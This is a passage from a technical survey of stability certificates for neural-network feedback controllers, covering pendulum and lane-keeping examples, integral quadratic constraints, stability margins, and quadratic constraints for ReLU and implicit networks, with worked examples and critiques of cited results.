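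The torque limit has its own local sector. Interval propagation through the output layer gives an upper bound $\bar u$ on the size of the commands the network can issue while its first layer is within limits. If $\bar u$ exceeds 0.7 Nm, the torque that reaches the pendulum is between $0.7/\bar u$ and 1 times the command. If $\bar u$ were 1.4 Nm, the sector would be $[0.5,1]$. Loose intervals inflate $\bar u$ and lower the bottom of the sector. The solver must then prove stability for a weaker motor than the real one, even if the true commands never reach the limit.

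The analysis therefore relies on assumptions about the first layer and the angle, which must hold throughout the ellipse. Containment conditions for the 32 first-layer neurons ensure that the first-layer assumptions hold. One more containment condition covers the angle, using the row $[1\;\;0]$ instead of a neuron's weights and 0.73 instead of its limit.

Yin and colleagues set the first-layer bound to 0.1. The lower slope is then $\tanh(0.1)/0.1=0.997$, so the first layer is almost exactly linear everywhere in the certified region, and most of the conservatism must come from the second layer, the torque limit, and the size of the strips. The width of the strips depends on the weights. For example, a neuron with a weight of 0.5 on the angle would confine a pendulum at rest to 0.2 rad. One version of the paper puts no limit on the torque and uses a first-layer bound of 0.5 and angles up to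 2.5 rad, for which $q$ reaches 76 per cent of $\theta$.

The solver finds a certificate, which Yin and colleagues plot over simulated trajectories in the plane of angle and angular velocity. It is an ellipse centred on the upright position at rest. The ellipse lies between the pairs of parallel lines that mark the limits of the first layer, and between the vertical lines $\theta=\pm0.73$. They do not report its area.

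The ellipse must tilt from upper left to lower right. At its rightmost point the pendulum is as far over as the certificate allows, and the next state must lie strictly inside the ellipse. The angle must therefore decrease in the next step, which requires a negative angular velocity. The hand-checked ellipse has the same tilt, with its rightmost point at $\theta=0.83$ and $\omega=-1.67$. The certificate covers a large lean if the pendulum is already on its way back, but only a smaller one if it is still falling. A pendulum that starts inside the ellipse, slightly to the right and moving right, leans further before it returns, even though $V$ decreases at every step.

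Every trajectory that starts in the ellipse converges to the upright position, and so do some that start outside it. The second claim needs no simulation, because the region of attraction is an open set and must therefore extend beyond any closed ellipse it contains. How far it extends has to be measured, and for this pendulum it extends well beyond the ellipse.

The proof also applies to a model that moves in steps of 0.02 seconds, whereas a real pendulum moves continuously. Ma and colleagues discretise their model with Euler's method, which assumes that the rates of change stay constant during each step. For the pendulum of Yin and colleagues without control, this method would make the fastest-decaying motion shrink by 29 per cent per step instead of the true 25 per cent. The certificate covers this modelling error only if the analysis includes a bound on it.

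## A lane-keeping car with an uncertain actuator: robust stability from integral quadratic constraints

An analysis can include a modelling error by treating it as an extra component of the loop with unknown but bounded behaviour. Yin and colleagues do this for a lane-keeping car whose wheels may not turn exactly as the network commands.

### A known plant and an unknown block

The uncertain plant is a known linear system connected to an unknown block $\Delta$:

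$$x(k+1)=Ax(k)+B_1q(k)+B_2u(k),\qquad p(k)=Cx(k)+D_1q(k)+D_2u(k),\qquad q=\Delta(p).$$

For a steering actuator, $p$ is the commanded angle and $q$ is the deviation from it, so the wheels turn by $p+q$. The block can have memory, so $q(k)$ may depend on all inputs up to step $k$. A block that returns $-0.1\,p(k)$ describes an actuator that always turns the wheels 10 per cent too little. One that returns $0.1\,p(k-1)$ adds 10 per cent of the previous command to the current one.

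The engineer doesn't know $\Delta$, but assumes it belongs to a set, such as all blocks with a gain of at most 0.1. The gain bound means that, up to any step, the sum of $q^2$ is at most 0.01 times the sum of $p^2$. A robust certificate must hold for every block in the set, and the robust region of attraction contains the starting states from which the loop converges for all of them.

The one-neuron loop of the previous section shows what such a guarantee costs. With an actuator error it becomes

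$$x(k+1)=1.2\,x(k)-\big(w(k)+q(k)\big),\qquad w=\tanh(x),\quad q=\Delta(w).$$

Without the error, the region of attraction ends near 5. If the actuator always delivers 10 per cent too little, the region ends where $0.2x=0.9\tanh(x)$, at about 4.499, so the robust region can't extend further.

A certificate reaches this limit. Suppose $|x|\le4.4$, so that $w$ lies between $0.227x$ and $x$. For every such $w$ and every $q$,

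$$(1.2x-w-q)^2+45\,(0.01w^2-q^2)\le0.992\,x^2.$$

The first term is $V(x(k+1))$ for $V(x)=x^2$, and 45 is the multiplier for the gain bound. When we sum this inequality over steps 0 to $N$, the multiplier's terms total at least zero, so $V(x(N+1))$ is at most $V(x(0))$ minus 0.008 times the sum of $V$ over those steps. The state therefore stays within 4.4 and converges to zero. The same multiplier works for every limit below 4.499, so the analysis is not conservative in this example.

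The proof guarantees only that $V$ never exceeds its starting value and eventually goes to zero. Unlike in the pendulum proof, $V$ need not fall at every step. If the state reaches zero just after a nonzero command, the block with the echo still has an output, which pushes the state away from zero.

### Integral quadratic constraints and the robust theorem

A gain bound is one case of an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). In general, the analysis passes $p$ and $q$ through a stable linear filter,

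$$\psi(k+1)=A_\Psi\psi(k)+B_{\Psi1}p(k)+B_{\Psi2}q(k),\qquad r(k)=C_\Psi\psi(k)+D_{\Psi1}p(k)+D_{\Psi2}q(k),$$

which starts at $\psi(0)=0$, and requires

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}r(k)^\top M\,r(k)\ge0\quad\text{for every }N\ge0.$$

The filter exists only in the analysis. For the gain bound, $r$ is the pair $(p,q)$, the filter has no state, and $M$ is a positive multiple of $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,-1)$. A filter with state can describe an actuator that follows slow commands accurately and fast ones poorly.

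A hard IQC is a constraint that holds for every $N$, while a soft IQC holds only for the sum over an infinite horizon. Yin and colleagues use hard IQCs, though extensions to soft ones exist. They do so because the local sector bounds are valid only inside the ellipsoid, and with a soft IQC the state could leave the ellipsoid before the sum became nonnegative.

The filter's state joins the plant's state in the extended state $\zeta=(x,\psi)$. The command is a linear function of the neuron outputs, so the next extended state and the filter's output are both linear in the stacked vector $s=(\zeta,w,q)$:

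$$\zeta(k+1)=F\,s(k),\qquad r(k)=H\,s(k),\qquad \zeta(k)=E\,s(k).$$

The matrices $F$ and $H$ combine the plant, the filter and the network's output weights, and $E$ just picks $\zeta$ out of $s$. The decrease condition becomes

$$F^\top PF-E^\top PE+H^\top MH+S(\Lambda)\prec0,$$

where $S(\Lambda)$ is the sector term from the pendulum's decrease condition, padded with zeros for the new variables. Along a trajectory this means

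$$V(\zeta(k+1))-V(\zeta(k))+r(k)^\top M\,r(k)+\text{(sector terms)}<0,\qquad V(\zeta)=\zeta^\top P\zeta,$$

except at the equilibrium. The solver chooses $P$, the neurons' multipliers and $M$ together, with $M$ restricted to matrices for which the IQC is known to hold. The containment condition keeps its form, with zeros after the row $W_i$ because the first layer doesn't read the filter. Summing over the steps, as in the small example, then proves that $\zeta$ stays in the ellipsoid and converges to zero.

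Because the filter starts at zero, the certified starting states are the slice of the ellipsoid at $\psi=0$, given by $x^\top P_xx\le1$, where $P_x$ is the upper-left block of $P$. A trajectory that starts in this slice can leave it once the filter state is nonzero. For example, if $x$ and $\psi$ are single numbers and $P$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the slice is the interval from −1 to 1, but the ellipsoid extends to $|x|=1.15$. To bound how far a car drifts across its lane, an engineer needs the ellipsoid's projection onto the plant states, which is larger than the slice.

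The theorem also assumes that the equilibrium is at the origin, that $\Delta(0)=0$, and that any memory inside $\Delta$ starts at zero. A steering column mounted one degree off centre violates $\Delta(0)=0$, because it turns the wheels even when the command is zero. The memory doesn't start at zero if the wheels are still moving from an earlier command when the controller takes over.

### The off-by-one constraint

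A sector bound treats each step separately, so it allows a neuron to respond weakly at one step and strongly at the next, even to the same input. The certificate must hold for the worst sequence of such changes, although a real tanh neuron is a fixed function and can't change in this way. The off-by-one IQC, which Yin and colleagues take from work on optimisation algorithms, partly accounts for the neuron being the same function at every step. It belongs to a family of constraints that Zames and Falb introduced in 1968.

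Suppose the slope of the activation function lies between $m$ and $L$ on the interval the analysis allows. For tanh on $[-\bar v,\bar v]$, $L=1$ and $m=1-\tanh^2(\bar v)$. Define

$$a(k)=L\,v(k)-w(k),\qquad b(k)=w(k)-m\,v(k).$$

The constraint is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}\big(a(k)-a(k-1)\big)\,b(k)\ge0,\qquad a(-1)=0.$$

To see why it holds, note that $a$ and $b$ never decrease as $v$ increases, so the curve of $b$ against $a$ never falls. Let $G(a)$ be the area under this curve from zero to $a$. $G$ is convex with slope $b$, so it lies above its tangents, and each term of the sum is at least $G(a(k))-G(a(k-1))$. These differences telescope, so the whole sum is at least $G(a(N))$, which is never negative.

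Individual terms can be negative, so the constraint has to be a sum over time, with a filter that stores the previous value. For example, if a tanh neuron's input is 2 and then 1, with $\bar v=2$, the two terms are about 0.85 and −0.55.

A fictitious neuron whose input stays at 1 while its output goes from 0.5 to 1 satisfies the sector bound $[0,1]$ at both steps. With $m=0$ and $L=1$, the terms of the off-by-one constraint are 0.25 and −0.5. Their sum is negative, so the constraint excludes this neuron. If the output instead goes from 1 to 0.5, the sum is 0.25 and the constraint is satisfied, but if the output then returns to 1, the sum becomes negative. The constraint therefore excludes persistent switching between the two outputs, but not every change in output at a fixed input.

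The filter needs one state per neuron. With four plant states and 64 neurons, $P$ grows from 4 by 4 to 68 by 68 if the constraint on $\Delta$ adds no filter states. The number of independent entries rises from 10 to 2,346, and the solver takes longer.

### The car and its certificate

The car travels at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. Its four states are its sideways distance $e$ from the lane edge (the reference line), its heading error $e_\theta$ relative to the road, and the rates of change of both. As in the pendulum example, the controller is a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by policy gradient with time steps of 0.02 seconds. It commands the front-wheel angle, which saturates at 30 degrees.

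Yin and colleagues add the unknown block $\Delta$ after the saturation, so the wheels turn by the saturated command plus $q$, the output of $\Delta$. The block can be any stable linear time-invariant system with a gain of at most 0.1. They set the first-layer bound to 0.6 and solve the problem with and without the off-by-one constraint.

| Constraints on the neurons | Trace of $P_x$ | $\det(P_x^{-1})$ | Largest first-layer bound with a solution |
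|---|---|---|---|
| Local sectors | 4.4 | $3.2\times10^5$ | 0.67 |
| Local sectors and off-by-one | 2.9 | $1.1\times10^6$ | 1.4 |

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state. The certified region's volume therefore grew by a factor of about 1.85 rather than 3.4, which in four dimensions is an average stretch of only 17 per cent per axis. Unlike a comparison of traces, this one doesn't depend on the units of the states.

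The increase in the feasible first-layer bound, from 0.67 to 1.4, is more striking. The lower slope of the first-layer sectors drops from 0.87 to 0.63, so the analysis works with a much looser description of each neuron once it takes the slopes into account. Both reported ellipsoids use a bound of 0.6, and a search over the wider range might have found a larger ellipsoid.

Only the actuator error is unknown in this problem, since the tanh curves and the saturation have exact formulas. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) keep quadratic constraints only for the unknown block and check the rest by branch and bound.

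The certificate also applies only to a straight road, although training included bends with radii down to 200 m. In the car model, a bend with a 200 m radius requires a steady steering angle of about 1.4 degrees. The network's only inputs are the four states, and its output is zero when they are all zero, so the car must settle away from the reference line to produce that angle. The equilibrium is then no longer at the origin.

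### Errors outside the assumed set

If the real error lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds. In the one-neuron example, a certificate for errors of up to 10 per cent covers the initial state 4.2. If the actuator delivers 20 per cent less than commanded, the region of attraction ends just below 4, and a state that starts at 4.2 diverges.

Delays are a more likely problem for the car. A steering system that responds one step late has the error $q(k)=p(k-1)-p(k)$. For a command that alternates between 1 and −1, the error is twice as large as the command, a gain twenty times the assumed limit. The error stays below 10 per cent only for commands that oscillate less than about 0.8 times a second. An actuator that approaches each new command exponentially would have to complete about 95 per cent of the change within one 0.02-second step to meet the limit.

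Such a delay can greatly affect stability. Without delay, the one-neuron loop shrinks a state near zero to a fifth of its size at each step. With a one-step delay, the loop becomes $x(k+1)=1.2x(k)-x(k-1)$ to first order, and the solutions of this equation oscillate without decaying.

A known delay can be included in the known plant by adding one state to store the previous command. For an uncertain delay, the analysis can use an IQC that permits large errors at high frequencies. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) adds the network's sector constraints as one more term alongside IQCs for delays and interval uncertainty. Allowing a larger set of errors usually makes the certified region smaller, or leaves none at all.

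The tyre model is a separate source of error, because the uncertain block perturbs only the steering. The model assumes that a tyre's sideways force is proportional to its slip angle, the angle between the directions in which the tyre points and moves. The trace of $P_x$ is 2.9, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 2.9. The certified region must therefore include a heading error of $1/\sqrt{2.9}\approx0.59$ rad, or 34 degrees, with the other three states at zero. In that state, even with no steering, the tyres in the linear model accelerate the car sideways at 80 m/s². This is about eight times the acceleration of gravity, whereas ordinary tyres on a dry road can produce roughly one times. The car model is therefore badly wrong in part of the certified region, and no bound on the steering error corrects this.

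### Stability margins

An engineer can look for the largest error that the loop provably tolerates instead of fixing the error's size in advance. Classical control measures this tolerance in two ways. The gain margin is the factor by which the actuator's response can grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the tolerable lag, expressed as an angle. Aviation regulators set requirements in these terms. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) computed linear margins and time-delay margins for networks that hover a simulated quadcopter. For networks with more than one hidden layer, it found no apparent relation between the margins and the architecture. The linear margins describe the loop only near its equilibrium.

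A loop can have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable under a small simultaneous change in both. The disk margin covers combined changes. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, multiply the command by a factor

$$f=\frac{1+\delta/2}{1-\delta/2},\qquad|\delta|<\alpha,$$

where $\delta$ is a complex number that may vary with frequency. With $\alpha=0.353$, the gain can vary between 0.70 and 1.43 times its nominal value, or the phase by 20 degrees. In the time domain, $\delta$ becomes an unknown block with a gain below $\alpha$. Its IQC has the same form as the car's, with an integral instead of a sum. The result then also covers nonlinear and time-varying errors, which makes the requirement stricter than the classical one.

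The resulting test is an LMI for a fixed controller and $\alpha$, and bisection on $\alpha$ finds the largest margin the test can certify. The test uses the global sector $[0,1]$ for the neurons. This works for a plant that isn't stable on its own because the controller has a linear path from measurement to command, which can stabilise the plant even when every neuron outputs zero.

Junnarkar and colleagues apply the method to a cart that carries a flexible rod. Their controller has two internal states and 16 tanh neurons, and a projection step during training enforces the margin. They trained each controller three times. Theirs earned an average reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000, compared with about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guaranteed margin and about 3,000 for each of two networks without a guarantee. Adding neurons therefore closed about half of the reward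 gap between the linear controller and the networks without a guarantee.

However, the guaranteed margin applies to a model with a rigid rod, while the rewards come from simulations with a flexible one. The margin doesn't cover the difference, so the certificate doesn't prove that the controller works on the flexible rod, although the simulations may show that it does. A sudden push on the base of the flexible rod at first moves its tip the other way. At high frequencies, the tip's response is therefore about −0.13 times that of the rigid model, far outside the permitted range of 0.70 to 1.43. Matching it would take $|\delta|\approx2.6$.

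### Keeping close to a reference loop

A region of attraction doesn't limit how far a system strays from its intended path on the way to the equilibrium. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds this deviation by comparing the uncertain loop with a linear reference loop that has a trusted controller and starts from the same state.

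Let $x$ and $\hat x$ be the states of the two loops. The difference between their commands has two parts. One is the difference between the network's outputs at $x$ and at $\hat x$, which the mean value theorem expresses as the network's derivative at an intermediate point times $x-\hat x$. The other is the training error, the amount by which the network differs from the trusted controller at $\hat x$. The analysis splits this error into a linear part and a remainder, and describes the remainder with an IQC. A matrix inequality then gives a number $\gamma$ with

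$$\|y-\hat y\|_2<\gamma\sqrt{\|d\|_2^2+\|\hat x\|_2^2},$$

where $y$ and $\hat y$ are the outputs, $d$ is the reference signal, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of a signal's squared size integrated over time. The method works in continuous time, so it leaves out sampling and computational delays. It also needs a differentiable network, which excludes ReLU.

For a hanging robot arm controlled by a network with 13 tanh neurons, Zenati and Aouf report $\gamma=0.04009$, a deviation of about 4 per cent. But their printed derivatives imply that, near the hanging position, the network pushes the arm away with a coefficient of 11.21, while gravity pulls it back with a coefficient of 10. The linearised deviation would then grow without limit, and no finite $\gamma$ could exist, so either the printed derivatives or the bound must be wrong.

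Zenati and Aouf also overstate the result in their plots, because $\gamma$ limits the integral of the squared deviation from the reference trajectory, not the peak deviation. They draw the bound as a band around the trajectory and conclude that the output stays inside it at all times, but the output can briefly leave the band without violating the inequality. For example, a pulse of height 1 that lasts a thousandth of a second has a norm of only 0.03. A second theorem does bound the peak, but they report no value of that bound for either of their examples.

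The other example is an Apollo-type lander descending through the Martian atmosphere, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons. The bounds on the relative deviation range from 9.88 to 19.92 per cent for the three position coordinates, and from 1.19 to 2.44 per cent for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings that started more than 8 km away in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other, the final errors stayed within 170 m in the first direction and 460 m in the second. Zenati and Aouf also plot two individual descents that stay inside the bounds, including one that the caption describes as a failed landing.

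## Loops with ReLU controllers: constraints that link neurons

The off-by-one constraint relates a neuron's output to its own output one step earlier. Constraints can also relate different neurons at the same step, because the neurons usually all apply the same activation function. Sector bounds don't use this fact, and an example with two neurons shows how loose they can be as a result.

### One neuron written as two

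Take again the loop $x(k+1)=1.2\,x(k)-\tanh(x(k))$, for which a local sector certified every $|x|$ below 4.9995. The same control law can be written with two neurons:

$$u=-2w_1+w_2,\qquad w_1=w_2=\tanh(x).$$

When $|x|\le\bar v$, both outputs lie between $\alpha x$ and $x$, with $\alpha=\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v$. Separate sectors allow the outputs to vary independently within this range. In the worst case, the first neuron outputs $w_1=\alpha x$ and the second outputs $w_2=x$. The next state is then $(2.2-2\alpha)x$, which is smaller in magnitude than $x$ only if $\alpha>0.6$. That requires $\bar v$ below about 1.51, so the certified interval is 70 per cent smaller for the same controller.

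The S-procedure is not to blame. At the limit $\alpha=0.6$, the multipliers 10 and 5 give

$$(1.2x-2w_1+w_2)^2-x^2+10(w_1-0.6x)(x-w_1)+5(w_2-0.6x)(x-w_2)\le0$$

for all $x$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the test certifies everything that separate sectors permit. For $\bar v=3$, the true loop shrinks the state by at least 13 per cent per step, while the sectors allow it to grow by 54 per cent.

Larger cancelling weights make this worse. With $u=-11w_1+10w_2$, which is still $-\tanh(x)$, separate sectors certify only $|x|$ below about 0.49. Ordinary training does not discourage such cancellation.

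### A slope constraint between two neurons

The slope between any two points on the tanh curve lies in $[0,1]$. Those two points can be the current inputs and outputs of two different neurons:

$$(w_1-w_2)\big((v_1-v_2)-(w_1-w_2)\big)\ge0.$$

In the example $v_1=v_2=x$, so the constraint becomes $-(w_1-w_2)^2\ge0$, which forces the outputs to be equal. For $\bar v=3$, a multiplier of 3 on the first neuron's sector and 5 on the link proves that $x^2$ decreases. For $\bar v=4.9$, multipliers of 2.5 and 130 are enough. For every limit below 4.9995, some finite multiplier works, so the link restores the full range, but the multiplier grows without bound as the limit approaches 4.9995. The link also certifies the loop with two cancelling neurons from the first section, which sector bounds could not certify.

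A network with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ such links, or 2,016 for 64 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues combine them with one nonnegative multiplier per pair. There is also a larger family, which Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, trace to work by Jan Willems and Roger Brockett around 1970:

$$\sum_{i,j}q_{ij}\,w_i\,(v_j-w_j)\ge0,$$

where the off-diagonal weights $q_{ij}$ are zero or negative and every row and column of weights has a nonnegative sum. The reason is a rearrangement inequality. For a slope in $[0,1]$, both $w$ and $v-w$ never decrease as $v$ increases. Pairing each $w_i$ with its own $v_i-w_i$ therefore gives at least as large a total as any other pairing.

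### Equilibria at which the links fail

The larger family requires every neuron to apply the same function, and that function must be zero at zero. In a stability test, $v$ and $w$ stand for deviations from the equilibrium, so the function that matters for neuron $i$ is the shifted one,

$$\delta\mapsto\tanh(v_{*,i}+\delta)-\tanh(v_{*,i}).$$

If two neurons have different pre-activations at the equilibrium, their shifted activation functions differ. For example, if two tanh neurons have equilibrium pre-activations of 0 and 1, and both pre-activations rise by 1, the first output rises by 0.762 and the second by only 0.202. A constraint linking the neurons' deviations from equilibrium would wrongly require these two changes to be equal, and a solver that used it could certify an unstable loop.

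The link between the unshifted values still holds, but it can't help a stability test. At the equilibrium its left side is $0.762\times(1-0.762)\approx0.18$, while the change in $V$ is zero. Any positive multiplier would make the sum positive there, so the multiplier must be zero. Links are therefore useful only between neurons with equal pre-activations at the equilibrium, as in a network without biases whose equilibrium is at the origin.

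Set-bounding tests have no such difficulty, because they only have to show that the next state lies in some set. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses pairwise links between unshifted values for networks with biases. Lipschitz estimates compare two arbitrary inputs, so they have the same difficulty as stability tests.

### The exact description of ReLU

Slope bounds have a second weakness for ReLU. Like the global sector, they and the links built on them allow every neuron to output zero. A local sector rules this out for tanh, but not for ReLU when the equilibrium is at zero pre-activation, because ReLU is zero for negative inputs however small the interval. So neither local sectors nor slope links can certify a bias-free ReLU network that stabilises an unstable plant.

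Three conditions describe ReLU exactly:

$$w\ge0,\qquad w\ge v,\qquad w^2=vw.$$

The equality means that $w$ is either 0 or $v$, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two. Since the third condition is an equality, its multiplier may have either sign.

A set-bounding test can use the two linear inequalities directly. In a stability test, a linear term would outweigh all the quadratic ones near the equilibrium, so the inequalities have to enter as products. The quantities $w_i$ and $w_i-v_i$ are nonnegative for every neuron, and so is the product of any two of them. With nonnegative weights this gives the family

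$$(w-v)^\top Q_1(w-v)+w^\top Q_2\,w+2\,w^\top Q_3(w-v)\ge0,$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are symmetric with nonnegative entries, and only the off-diagonal entries of $Q_3$ need to be nonnegative. Its diagonal is free because $w_i(w_i-v_i)=0$.

The products can certify what slope links can't. Take the plant $x(k+1)=1.2x(k)+u(k)$ with

$$u=-w_1+w_2,\qquad w_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad w_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

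which is simply $u=-x$. With $v_1=x$ and $v_2=-x$, expanding the terms confirms that

$$(w_1-w_2-x)^2=w_1(w_1-v_1)+w_2(w_2-v_2)-(w_1-v_1)(w_2-v_2)-w_1w_2.$$

The first two terms on the right are zero, and the last two subtract nonnegative products. The left side must then be zero, so $w_1-w_2=x$. The constraints therefore recover the control law exactly, and the next state is $0.2x$.

*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) describes its constraint as the most general one obtainable from the sector and slope bounds together with the known properties of scalar ReLU. *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks* (Richardson, Turner and colleagues, 2024) uses ReLU-specific constraints to strengthen two classical stability tests, the circle and Popov criteria.

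### What a complete set contains and costs

A set of quadratic constraints for a layer of ReLUs is complete if it contains every quadratic constraint that the layer satisfies. Vahedi Noori, Hu, Dullerud and Seiler derived such a set before their 2026 paper. The condition follows from fixing the signs of the pre-activations. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix of signs, let $D_+$ be the same matrix with each −1 replaced by 0, and let $s$ hold the absolute values of the pre-activations. Then $v=Ds$ and $w=D_+s$. A matrix $M$ therefore gives a valid constraint exactly when, for every choice of signs,

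$$s^\top\begin{bmatrix}D\\ D_+\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}M\begin{bmatrix}D\\ D_+\end{bmatrix}s\ge0\quad\text{for all }s\ge0.$$

A matrix is copositive if its quadratic form is nonnegative on all vectors with nonnegative entries. Ten neurons require 1,024 copositivity conditions, and 64 neurons require about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Each condition is also hard to check for large matrices. The usual substitute requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with nonnegative entries, which is sufficient for copositivity but in general not necessary.

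Even the complete set of quadratic constraints can't distinguish ReLU from the flipped function $\min(0,v)$, because a quadratic form has the same value at $(v,w)$ and $(-v,-w)$. Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe the set as tight up to this sign invariance. The ambiguity is harmless in a loop without biases, because the flipped loop has the same trajectories as the original with all signs reversed.

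### Stability tests for ReLU loops

Scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same number. In a bias-free loop, multiplying the initial state by ten therefore multiplies the state at every later step by ten. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) proves that local and global asymptotic stability coincide for these loops. There is thus no bounded region of attraction to estimate, and a test should return a global certificate whenever the loop is asymptotically stable. If the paper's LMI has no solution, it uses the dual LMI to look for evidence of instability.

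A non-conservative test would succeed for every stable loop. Gramlich and Pauli presented work with this aim, *Non-conservative Stability Analysis of Linear Systems in Feedback with ReLU Neural Networks*, in Prague on 30 April 2026. It uses quadratic constraints and LMIs to address global asymptotic stability. Their earlier paper with colleagues, *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich et al., 2021), used Zames–Falb multipliers that relate a neuron's values to both earlier and later ones.

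An exact description of the neurons isn't enough for a non-conservative test, because the Lyapunov function may still have the wrong shape. Consider

$$x(k+1)=-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x(k))+0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x(k)).$$

Each step multiplies a positive state by $-2$ and a negative state by $-0.3$. Every two steps therefore multiply the state by 0.6, so the loop is stable. No quadratic Lyapunov function can show this, because in one dimension it must have the form $V=px^2$, which quadruples after a step from a positive state. The function $V=x^2+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ decreases at every step, from $6x^2$ to $4x^2$ when the state is positive and from $x^2$ to $0.54x^2$ when it is negative.

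Lifting, which combines several steps into one larger system, also works here, and the 2024 paper on recurrent ReLU networks uses it. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead use an IQC whose filter stores the neurons' last $N$ inputs and outputs. This IQC can include the product of a nonnegative quantity from one neuron and that of another up to $N$ steps earlier. The Lyapunov function $V$ also depends on the filter's state, so it can take more forms.

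Their example is a loop with two ReLUs, for which they bound the gain from disturbance to output, meaning the largest ratio between the norms of the two signals:

| Description of the neurons | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, lifted | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope in $[0,1]$, with filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
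| Slope in $[0,1]$, lifted | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The true gain is at least 1, because a single positive pulse in the first disturbance channel passes through the first ReLU unchanged, and its effect on the plant then keeps both ReLUs off. The bound of 1.136 is therefore at most 14 per cent too high. The slope-based bound stops improving at 1.698, so storing more steps doesn't make up for the missing ReLU constraints. The computation took 0.46 seconds for $N=0$ and 1.3 seconds for $N=3$, but these times for two neurons are little guide to the time needed for 64.

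For a single ReLU, *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) likewise found larger certified stability margins than Zames–Falb multipliers or earlier static constraints gave.

### Implicit networks as static controllers

In an implicit network, neurons needn't be arranged in layers, and each may depend on any other at the same instant. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, write the controller as

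$$\eta=\varphi(W\eta+Uy+b),\qquad u=Ky+V\eta+d,$$

where $y$ is the measurement and $\eta$ is the vector of neuron outputs. The controller solves the first equation afresh at every step, so it has no memory. A feedforward network is the special case in which $W$ connects each layer only to later ones.

The equation could have several solutions or none. Their first theorem guarantees exactly one if the activations have slopes between −1 and 1 and the largest eigenvalue of $|W|$, the matrix of absolute values, is below 1. This eigenvalue is zero for a feedforward network. The stability theorem then uses essentially the decrease condition from the pendulum section, with one multiplier per neuron. Because this condition doesn't link neurons, the same LMI also proves global stability around a nonzero equilibrium, provided the sector bounds hold as slope bounds.

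Their worked example controls $x(k+1)=1.2x(k)+u(k)$ with two leaky ReLUs, $\varphi(z)=\max(z,0.5z)$, each of which receives both outputs as well as the state:

$$\eta_1=\varphi(x+0.3\eta_1+0.2\eta_2),\qquad \eta_2=\varphi(-x+0.2\eta_1+0.3\eta_2),\qquad u=0.7(\eta_2-\eta_1).$$

The largest eigenvalue of $|W|$ is 0.5. The cost is the sum of $x^2+0.05u^2$ over all steps, discounted by a factor of 0.98 per step. A performance version of the LMI bounds the cost by $1.3006\,x(0)^2$, while the exact cost is $1.0744\,x(0)^2$. The global test would fail with ordinary ReLUs, but it works for this unstable plant because a leaky ReLU with these slopes lies in the sector $[0.5,1]$, which excludes the zero function.

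The 21 per cent gap arises because the sector and slope bounds for leaky ReLU also allow both neurons to follow the line $0.5z$, which would make the cost exactly $1.3006\,x(0)^2$. Linking the neurons by slopes therefore can't lower the figure, but linking them by products can. In this network the two pre-activations have opposite signs, so on the line $0.5z$ the differences $\eta_i-z_i$ would have a negative product, whereas for leaky ReLU both differences are nonnegative. Adding the products of these differences and of the quantities $\eta_i-0.5z_i$, together with the equality $(\eta_i-z_i)(\eta_i-0.5z_i)=0$, certifies any bound above the exact cost.

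Calafiore and El Ghaoui also prove that a neural controller can outperform every finite-order linear one. For $x(k+1)=1.5x(k)+u(k)$ with $|u|\le1$ and $x(0)$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, a controller with two ReLUs can produce $u=-1.5x$, clipped at ±1. The expected sum of $x^2$, discounted by $\beta$ per step, is then $\tfrac13+\tfrac{\beta}{36}$. Any linear controller, with or without memory, gives at least $\tfrac13+\tfrac{\beta}{12}$.

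The theorem requires the linear controllers to stay within the limits without clipping. A linear gain of −1.5 connected to an actuator that clips at ±1 would behave exactly like the neural controller. The result therefore supports letting the actuator saturate, which an engineer can do without a network.

### Constraints fitted to an interval

Tanh has no exact quadratic description, but a constraint can follow its curve more closely than a sector does. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, compute such constraints for a chosen interval. Each has the form

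$$q(v,w)=c_1v^2+c_2w^2+c_3vw+c_4v+c_5w+c_6\ge0.$$

A quadratic program chooses the coefficients so that $q$ is positive at sampled points of the curve and negative at selected points off it, with penalties for violations. A second program then verifies each candidate on the whole interval. For tanh on $[-20,20]$, the verification replaces the curve with constants in the tails and polynomials of degree seven on eight inner intervals, with an error bound for each. It proves $q\ge0$ by writing $q$ in terms of sums of squares, which can't be negative. This gives eight fitted constraints, plus $1-w^2\ge0$.

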